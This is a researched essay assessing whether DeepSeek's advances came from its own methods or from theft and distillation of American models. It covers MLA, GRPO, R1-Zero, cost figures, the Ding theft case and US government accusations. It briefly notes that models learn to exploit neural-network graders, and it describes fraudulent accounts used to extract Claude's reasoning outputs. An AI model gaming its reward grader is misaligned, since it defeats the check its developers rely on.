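# DeepSeek's innovations and the claim that China will catch up in AI by espionage

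## What did Aschenbrenner claim about theft, and what thefts are known?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a general model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. Both came close to the best American systems, although US rules denied China the most advanced chips. DeepSeek's engineers published many of their methods. The releases reopened an argument about how China might catch up in AI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had argued in Situational Awareness, a series of essays, that China could catch up with the United States by building more computing power and stealing American methods. Critics cited DeepSeek as a counterexample because its progress seemed to come largely from its own inventions.

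### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it awkward but not impossible to steal. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

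Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how for building better models or building them with less computation. They include the model's design, the sequence of training steps and practical tricks. Toner notes that such a secret is often only a few sentences long, and these secrets frequently move between companies and countries when researchers change jobs.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A laboratory with 10,000 chips and a training method ten times as efficient as its rival's can therefore match that rival's 100,000 chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It has changed the rules several times and loosened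 those on chips in late 2025, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), testimony to a US government commission by Toner's colleague Andrew Lohn. These controls restrict only physical compute, so China could still increase its effective compute by stealing more efficient algorithms.

### The argument

Aschenbrenner discussed theft in two chapters, "Lock Down the Labs" and "The Free World Must Prevail". In the second, he wrote that China's path was to ["outbuild the US and steal the algorithms"]. Outbuilding the US would take chips and electricity. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B cost two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip for the same performance, which he thought China could afford. For the largest computing clusters, he expected power to be scarcer than chips, and over the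 previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the whole United States has.

Situational Awareness described other ways China could compete, but theft worried Aschenbrenner most. He called the failure to protect algorithmic secrets "probably the most likely way" for China to stay competitive in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields.

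He estimated that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and that they improve efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2. At that rate, efficiency rises 10-fold in two years and 100-fold in four, so if American laboratories kept a few years' worth of methods secret, a Chinese laboratory would need a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to match them. By comparison, he guessed that export controls tripled what Chinese laboratories paid for compute, which is equivalent to about one year of algorithmic progress.

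A 100-fold gap opens in four years only if Chinese laboratories find no improvements themselves, an assumption that matters a good deal for DeepSeek. If they instead start level and improve by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year on their own, against 0.5 in America, the gap after four years is a factor of 10 to the power 0.4, or about 2.5. How much China could gain by stealing American methods therefore depends on how fast it invents its own. Aschenbrenner gave no estimate of that rate beyond expecting American laboratories to be years ahead by default.

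He expected the gap to widen because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods and would soon need new ones. Until a couple of years earlier, laboratories had published nearly everything, so companies everywhere could build fairly good models from published methods. The leading laboratories were also approaching what he called the data wall, where they would run out of training text and a larger cluster would no longer yield a better model. He expected them to get past it with new techniques, including reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for good answers) and synthetic training data, and he expected China to be stuck without those techniques. He wrote that, with security as it stood, American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, between June 2025 and June 2026. DeepSeek-R1, which was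 trained with reinforcement learning, appeared seven months after the essays.

Aschenbrenner thought a thief who took the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, would gain little without the recipe behind them. The danger would come once a model could do AI research by itself, because China could then steal its weights, use copies of the model to develop better AI and wipe out any American lead. He still wanted work on protecting weights to begin at once, because he thought the necessary hardware and data centres would take years to develop.

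### What he granted about Chinese skill

Aschenbrenner wrote that Chinese laboratories were "definitely capable of training large models" and placed their best work level with that of the second tier of American laboratories. He also credited the Chinese company Baidu with one of the first modern papers on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. But he said that Chinese developers often copied American open releases, citing Yi-34B, a Chinese model whose design seemed to differ from that of Meta's Llama 2 by a few lines of code. He added that China did not seem to have driven any of the key breakthroughs of recent years.

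Aschenbrenner's argument relied heavily on Chinese competence, as his footnote on tacit knowledge shows. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily write down, and some people had objected that stolen secrets would be useless to a laboratory without it. Aschenbrenner replied that running a huge training job is delicate, hands-on work, but that Chinese teams already had the skill because they ran such jobs themselves. He thought the algorithmic recipe they would also need could be passed to them in a one-hour call.

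The objection is stronger for other technologies. Lohn gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Keeping one running takes decades of experience spread across teams of engineers, so stolen designs would not be enough. Aschenbrenner's answer works only if training a model depends less on such experience, and if the people who receive the recipe are already skilled.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

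A reader could take these chapters to mean that China cannot innovate, that it will rely on theft, or that theft would help it greatly. DeepSeek's record bears differently on each of these claims.

Aschenbrenner never quite claimed that China cannot innovate, which a single substantial Chinese invention would be enough to refute. His sentence about key breakthroughs describes the recent past and is hedged with "seem", and he warned readers against counting China out. But he came close to making that claim about the techniques he considered most important when he said that China would be stuck at the data wall without American methods.

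Aschenbrenner did forecast that China will rely on theft, though he hedged with "probably". A Chinese laboratory that gets near the frontier with its own methods is evidence against that forecast, and several such laboratories are stronger evidence. One company cannot settle the matter, because other laboratories may behave differently and the same company can invent one method and steal the next.

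How much theft would help China depends on what American laboratories know that Chinese ones do not. Even if DeepSeek invented everything in its papers, OpenAI's unpublished methods could still help it greatly. DeepSeek's skill narrows the gap that theft could close, but it also means China has the competent engineers assumed in the tacit-knowledge footnote. Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories requires only that theft would help China greatly, but his deadline of 12 to 24 months also depends on the forecast.

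Someone can worry about theft from American AI companies and still think that China innovates, as Toner did in her testimony. She told the senators that Chinese AI scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative" and that policy that assumes otherwise would be mistaken. She also described American AI companies as vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders, and asked for better protection.

### The thefts on public record

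Only one widely reported case involves the kind of secret that Aschenbrenner ranked highest. Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), reprinted from the New York Times, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models, so the theft included discussions of methods but no model weights. Fortune (2024) reported that the hacker had no suspected tie to a foreign government, and that OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not alert the FBI. Aschenbrenner, who worked there at the time, responded with a memo to the board about the risk of theft by foreign governments. Nobody has shown that the material reached a Chinese laboratory.

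The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. From spring 2022 to spring 2023, Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes app on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

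Aschenbrenner cited Ding's arrest as a case of stolen "key AI code" and thought there were probably many more such thefts. After the trial, the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026) listed the stolen secrets more exactly. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. These secrets are about compute, and the list includes no model weights or recipe for training a better model.

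Ding had meanwhile founded a company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. It is doubtful that he could have. An expert witness, Steve Novak, told the jury that some of the information in the 105 documents at issue would be valuable to competitors, but that nobody could copy Google's data centre technology from them (Miller, 2026, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*). No Chinese AI laboratory is publicly known to have used the files.

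In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which require proof that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only an "intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

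Ding received a sentence of about a year. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported. The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in the theft or benefited from it, which doesn't establish whether the company built anything with the documents. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI have nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

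The acquittal makes Ding's case a weaker example of what Aschenbrenner feared, which was theft by an intelligence service with a state's resources. It matters less to how China catches up, because a private Chinese company can use a stolen design even if no official ordered the theft.

Other incidents are further from his argument because none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. Aschenbrenner mentions that ordinary cybercriminals had stolen chip designs from Nvidia. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American laboratories. Toner thinks much of it could help to train advanced models, but she names no Chinese recipient. Lohn mentions a leak of Anthropic's code that spring and assumes, plausibly, that Chinese developers combed through it. American companies also accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which is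 training a model on the outputs of another. Toner says this cannot yield the other model's weights.

### Why an absence of detected theft proves little

How much we can infer from this thin record depends on how often thefts become public. Suppose the public learns of one serious theft in five, a figure invented for illustration. Someone who initially sees a 50% chance that Chinese laboratories have stolen important algorithmic secrets, and then hears of no case, should lower that probability only slightly, to about 44%.

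The known cases suggest that detection is indeed poor. Ding copied files for about a year at a company that Aschenbrenner thought probably had the best security of any AI laboratory. He believed Ding was caught only because he later started conspicuous companies in China. The public learned of the OpenAI intrusion from a newspaper more than a year after it happened. Both cases left digital traces, whereas a researcher who explains a training method to a new employer over lunch leaves none. Model weights would be harder to steal unnoticed because the file is so large.

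Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that American laboratories were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research every night. An empty record supports that assumption no more than it supports the view that no theft has happened.

Lohn says that China's motives for stealing AI were limited until recently but are now growing, partly because the newest American models are useful for finding security flaws and are not on general sale. Aschenbrenner expected the full force of Chinese espionage only after China's leaders grasped the importance of AGI. If either is right, a lack of known thefts in 2024 would be weak evidence about 2026. Aschenbrenner's deadline passed in June 2026 without public proof of the leak he predicted, but a secret that can be explained in an hour's phone call could have leaked without outsiders knowing.

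Published methods give outsiders firmer evidence. When a company describes how it built a model, other researchers can compare each technique with what was already public at the time and judge how much of it was new.

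## What did DeepSeek invent, and how does it count against the claim?

DeepSeek described its main methods in a series of papers that began in early 2024. Most of these methods get more work out of each chip, which raises what Aschenbrenner calls effective compute. He had expected China to raise it largely by stealing American methods.

### Multi-head latent attention

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each new token, it runs a step called attention, which draws information from the text so far. For every earlier token, the model computes two lists of numbers: a key, which it compares with the current token, and a value, which holds the information it retrieves if the key matches well. Recomputing these lists at every step would be slow, so the model keeps them in memory. With long texts, they take up so much memory that they limit how many users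 a chip can serve.

Attention runs in parallel copies called heads. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 128 heads in each layer and 128 numbers in each key and value. Ordinary attention would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores a summary instead. The model multiplies its internal representation of a token by a matrix that shrinks it from 7,168 numbers to 512. Other matrices expand those 512 numbers into keys and values for all 128 heads. Training adjusts the matrices together, so the model learns a summary that loses little of what it needs. The token's position in the text does not fit this scheme, so the model stores it in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share. The model therefore stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer than if it stored every head's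 keys and values.

V3 has 61 layers and accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for a text of that length would take up about 512 gigabytes without compression, but MLA reduces this to about 9 gigabytes.

Comparing MLA with ordinary attention overstates what DeepSeek added, because engineers already knew how to save memory by making heads share keys and values. If V3's 128 heads shared eight sets of keys and values, each layer would store 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token, 3.6 times as many as with MLA. That ratio is a better measure of DeepSeek's contribution. DeepSeek published MLA in May 2024 with an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, a month before Situational Awareness appeared.

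### Group relative policy optimization

Reinforcement learning needs a baseline for its rewards, because a correct answer to an easy question should earn less credit than one to a hard question. The usual method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets the baseline from a second model that learns to predict the reward. This second model is typically about as large as the model that answers the questions, and it takes up a lot of memory.

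Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did without it. In their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and the program scores each answer against the rest of the group. An answer with reward r gets this score, called its advantage:

advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

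Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gives four answers to a question, two of them right. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in steps of limited size. If only one of the four is right, it gets about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If all four are right, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

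Shao and colleagues published GRPO in February 2024. It raised a small model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Its advantage over PPO is mostly that it needs fewer resources. When DeepSeek's engineers later compared the two on MATH, PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. Other researchers have since altered the formula. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and *DRA-GRPO* (2025) recounts that Liu and colleagues proposed dropping this step.

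### Mixture of experts and FP8 training

A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek did not invent the idea. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 1991, and Google researchers had built large language models on it years before V3.

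DeepSeek's version splits the experts into smaller ones. If a layer has 16 experts and the router picks two, there are 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four and the router picks eight of the resulting 64, there are about 4.4 billion possible combinations for the same amount of calculation. Each mixture-of-experts layer in V3 has 256 experts, from which the router picks eight, plus one that handles every token.

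Routers tend to overuse a few experts, so the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier designs discouraged this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. V3 relies mainly on an adjustable bonus for each expert, which the training program lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises when it is underused. The bonus affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their output counts. In a trial on a 229-billion-parameter model, this change raised the score on a programming test from 40.2 to 46.3, though the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

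FP8 training uses 8-bit numbers where most laboratories used 16-bit ones, which saves memory and in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values. The standard method rescales a whole table of numbers so that the largest one fits, but a single extreme value then pushes all the others towards zero. DeepSeek's engineers rescaled small groups, such as 128 numbers at a time, so that an extreme value reduces precision only in its own group. They also found that Nvidia's H800 chip lost too much precision when adding up 8-bit products, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, so their program moved the running total after every 128 products to a part of the chip that adds more precisely. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

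Much of this was already public. The V3 report cites research on low-precision training dating back to 2017, as well as Nvidia's 8-bit software, and Nvidia had announced that its next chips would support rescaling in small groups. DeepSeek's engineers claim they were the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model.

Other parts of V3 suit DeepSeek's hardware. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with the first export controls. V3's router never sends a token to more than four servers, and the engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. American laboratories had faster links and less need for such measures, so DeepSeek probably did not get them from one.

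### The R1-Zero experiment

Before 2025, developers usually taught a model to reason by showing it many worked solutions and then applying reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's engineers suspected that human solutions limit what a model can discover, and tested this by training a model, R1-Zero, without them (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

DeepSeek's engineers started from the base version of V3, which had only learned to predict text. They gave the model a short instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program checked its mathematics answers against known solutions and ran its code against test cases. The program gave one reward for a correct result and another for the right format. The engineers did not grade the reasoning itself, because they had found that models learn to exploit a grader that is a neural network. They also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check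 automatically. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the answers. That made about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem several times and only the most common answer counted. The first version of the paper, in January 2025, gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) records. The version published in Nature that September also gives 77.9%. During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although no one had given it examples of doing so.

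Reinforcement learning may have strengthened an ability that V3's base version already partly had. That version had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and the engineers think this let it produce plausible solutions for the reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, the model they released for general use, the engineers added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, about 800,000 further training examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics examination, barely above R1-Zero, but on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, it scored 87.6 to R1-Zero's 24.7.

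American researchers quickly adopted the approach. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought R1 might have influenced almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

### What the models cost

The final training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives the famous figure of $5.576 million. Sanderson and colleagues compare V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that performs about as well or slightly worse. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, 11 times as many.

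Llama 3.1 405B differs from V3 in many ways, most notably in using all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so the mixture-of-experts design could account for nearly all of V3's saving in chip-hours. The gains from FP8 may have done little more than offset the H800's slower links and the work of routing tokens to experts. Llama is an easy model to beat on efficiency because Meta chose a design without experts. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their chip-hours, so outsiders cannot tell whether V3 took fewer to train than the best American models of its size.

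The $5.6 million covers one successful training run. By DeepSeek's own account, it leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The figure is also calculated as rent, so it doesn't reflect what the company paid for its chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok, a scholar at Stanford University, quotes unnamed experts who thought the total could exceed $1 billion. Mok found no solid evidence against DeepSeek's figure for the run itself, but considered it unfair to compare it with American companies' total spending on data centres.

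R1 cost another $294,000 to train, on 512 H800 chips, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. At $2 an hour, that would buy 147,000 chip-hours, about a twentieth of what V3 took. The $294,000 excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on.

### Who makes the objection

Philipp Dubach is one of the few critics who have used DeepSeek to answer Aschenbrenner directly. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), he argues that China reached the frontier through published papers and reverse engineering, and that Aschenbrenner "correctly predicted diffusion but identified the wrong channel". He adds that if rivals can reproduce the work, locking down the laboratories guards against the wrong threat. But Dubach describes the prediction as being about stolen weights, whereas Aschenbrenner thought China was more likely to steal methods. Dubach also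 gives DeepSeek less credit for invention than its papers support, since reverse engineering is a form of learning from others.

*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post partly written by AI, marks one of Aschenbrenner's forecasts as clearly wrong. In Edison's wording, the forecast was that open models would fade and secret algorithms would give America a durable advantage. Edison cites MLA and DeepSeek's fine-grained experts as real advances and puts the best Chinese models three to six months behind the frontier. One reader replied that open models were still far behind. Edison conceded that the durable advantage was a separate and more open question, and suggested that locking down the laboratories "buys time, not denial". Aschenbrenner could accept that, since he wanted a lead to give America time to act carefully.

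Other writers cite DeepSeek in arguments about export controls and do not discuss espionage. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on chips cannot stop all progress, because some better algorithms help even at small scale. In their experiments with small models, the gains from such algorithms were equivalent to using up to 3.5 times as much compute. However, they class mixture of experts, the likely source of most of V3's saving, among the methods that help mainly when a developer has a lot of compute. Mok thinks scarcity led DeepSeek to innovate but still supports the controls.

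### What the inventions can and cannot rule out

The papers refute the crude view that China cannot innovate. They also count against Aschenbrenner's milder remark that China did not seem to have driven any recent breakthroughs, since MLA and GRPO had already been published when he made it. Even if these are efficiency improvements and not breakthroughs, Aschenbrenner gave such improvements much of the credit for AI progress, and DeepSeek's make his 100-fold gap unlikely.

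A published invention is weaker evidence of whether DeepSeek also took secrets. MLA and GRPO are unlikely to have been stolen. DeepSeek developed both over several papers, and the R1 paper names Junxiao Song as the engineer who proposed GRPO. Publishing a stolen method would also risk its owner recognising it, and no American laboratory is known to have claimed either one. It is less clear whether DeepSeek stole anything it left out of its papers. The V3 report gives few details about how the engineers chose and filtered 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, and stolen know-how of that kind could improve a model without appearing in a paper.

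The careers of DeepSeek's staff make it less likely that the company gained many secrets by hiring people from American laboratories. In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston examined the careers of the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, more than half had never left the country to study or work, and nearly a quarter had spent some time at American institutions. Mok likewise reports that DeepSeek hired mainly recent graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. The company could still receive secrets from hackers or from friends who work at American laboratories.

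### Did DeepSeek learn from o1?

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. The actual gap was shorter, because DeepSeek had already used an R1-series model to help train V3, which came out in December.

OpenAI kept o1's method and full reasoning private, but it revealed that it had used reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length before answering, and that the results were far better. Competitors therefore knew which approach to try and that it worked.

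DeepSeek already had part of the method seven months before o1 appeared, when Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to mathematics. But they limited answers to 1,024 tokens and scored them with a trained model, and the improvement was about five percentage points. R1-Zero could write more than 32,000 tokens, received its rewards from simple rules and improved by 62 points. The main novelty was very long reasoning, which o1 had already demonstrated publicly. DeepSeek most likely took the goal from o1 and worked out its own method. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

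A leak could also explain the speed. The recipe for R1-Zero fits in a few sentences, so someone could easily have passed it on in the one-hour call that Aschenbrenner imagined. But its simplicity also makes independent discovery more believable, because a skilled team that knew such a recipe existed would not have had to try many before finding one that worked. In that case, theft would have saved DeepSeek a few months at most. Aschenbrenner expected China to be stuck without American reinforcement learning methods, which holds up only if there was a leak. If DeepSeek instead learned from o1's visible success, better security would not have prevented it, since OpenAI had to show what o1 could do to sell it.

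DeepSeek kept inventing after R1. In 2025 its researchers published a form of sparse attention, in which the model consults only some of the earlier tokens. Sanderson and colleagues report a ninefold speed-up when the model processes text and a sixfold speed-up when training works backwards through the model to correct it. American researchers had published the general idea in 2019. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used a refined version in which the model learns which tokens to consult, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Edison credits DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model, with real advances in design but places it several months behind the best American models.

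## How much did DeepSeek depend on copying the outputs of American models?

DeepSeek could have developed its own training methods and still taken some of its training data from American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and three US government agencies accuse it of distillation, or training its models on the outputs of American ones.

### What a model's outputs can teach

Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015. A smaller model, the student, learned to match the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, gave to every possible answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might put 90% on Canberra and 8% on Sydney, and the student would learn from both numbers. But a company that buys access to a rival's model doesn't get the probabilities this would require, as Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects'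 *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

The method now called distillation is simpler. Engineers send a stronger model many prompts, save the replies, throw out the bad ones and train their own model to predict the rest token by token. They can also have the stronger model grade their model's answers or write new problems for reinforcement learning. Their model picks up facts, style and ways of solving problems. Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers, are especially useful, which is one reason OpenAI kept o1's private.

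A teacher model's replies do not contain its weights, architecture or training code, so DeepSeek could not have copied MLA or its 8-bit training from a rival's answers. A company that distils also needs its own base model to train. Toner describes distillation as a way to speed up or skip some stages of development.

Experiments have given different results on how much a model gains from training on another model's answers. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. A 13-billion-parameter model mostly learned ChatGPT's tone, and raising the amount of training text from 25 million to 150 million tokens hardly improved its scores in knowledge, programming and mathematics.

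DeepSeek's engineers got a very different result when they distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, the model solved 72.6% of the problems on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 47.0% when they used reinforcement learning instead. R1's examples included long reasoning, which probably accounts for much of the difference from the Berkeley result.

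DeepSeek released this model and several like it with the word "Distill" in their names. In the Nature version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) present them as a cheaper way to give people strong reasoning models. They are not evidence that DeepSeek copied anyone, because DeepSeek trained them on the outputs of its own model.

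### The accusations

In January 2025, days after R1 came out, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) reported that he did not describe the evidence. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning traces that OpenAI normally hides.

OpenAI raised the subject again in a February 2026 memo to the US House select committee on China, writing that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, according to The News. DeepSeek did not immediately comment. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using the outputs to train R1's successor. Evidence about a successor would not show how DeepSeek built R1.

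Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with the company's model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the company. Prompts from these accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a list of criteria. Other prompts asked for politically safe answers to questions about subjects such as dissidents. Anthropic wrote that the three companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Its figures show how much the companies used Claude, which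 is a poor guide to how much their models improved. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has long supported export controls.

The broadest accusation came in a September 2026 joint advisory from the US signals intelligence agency, the cybersecurity agency and the FBI (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They wrote that DeepSeek used it to make training data for V3 and R1, and called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of that data.

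### DeepSeek's denial and China's reply

While Nature was reviewing the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers answered the January 2025 accusation by telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. They also wrote that V3's base version learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly, as most models trained on recent web text do.

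These statements do not rule out that, after V3's first stage of training, DeepSeek used other companies' models or OpenAI outputs other than reasoning examples. For the later stages, the V3 report describes data from DeepSeek's own models and human checkers, but DeepSeek has not published the data, so outsiders cannot confirm this.

Huan Sun, the Ohio State researcher, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But he thought the results of other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's recipe worked well enough without such examples.

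China's commerce ministry responded to the September 2026 advisory within a day or so. It called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. For example, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese ones, according to Lambert in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. The Chinese models were open-weight, though, so Nvidia did not need fraudulent accounts to use them.

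China's foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry did not address any of the claims about particular companies. By 10 September, none of the six companies was publicly known to have rebutted those claims.

### The advisory and the release dates

Most of the American models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek came out after the original V3 (December 2024) and the original R1 (January 2025).

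| American model on the list | Release | Next release of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1 update, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
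| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI sold no models under those names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

The agencies date this distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after that. Their account would make more sense if they used the names V3 and R1 for every version of those models, because DeepSeek could have trained V3.2 on outputs from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. That still would not fit the agencies' dates, and it would not explain R1. DeepSeek last updated R1 that year in May, so no version released in 2025 can have been trained on outputs from those three models or Grok 4. Perhaps the agencies were careless with dates, or DeepSeek collected some of the outputs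 for a model that it later released under another name.

The list does not include OpenAI's o1, which matters more for the original R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not reason at length before answering, as o1 does. They could have given DeepSeek facts, style and short solutions, but were a poor source for the long reasoning that made R1 famous. The agencies say in general terms that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but the skills they list for DeepSeek include legal work, writing and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools. They list mathematics for Moonshot but not for DeepSeek.

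The agencies may have unpublished evidence about o1. Their published evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models is stronger for later versions than for the January 2025 version of R1. They give no figure for DeepSeek alone, and they do not show which outputs went into which version or how much any version improved as a result.

### How much distillation explains

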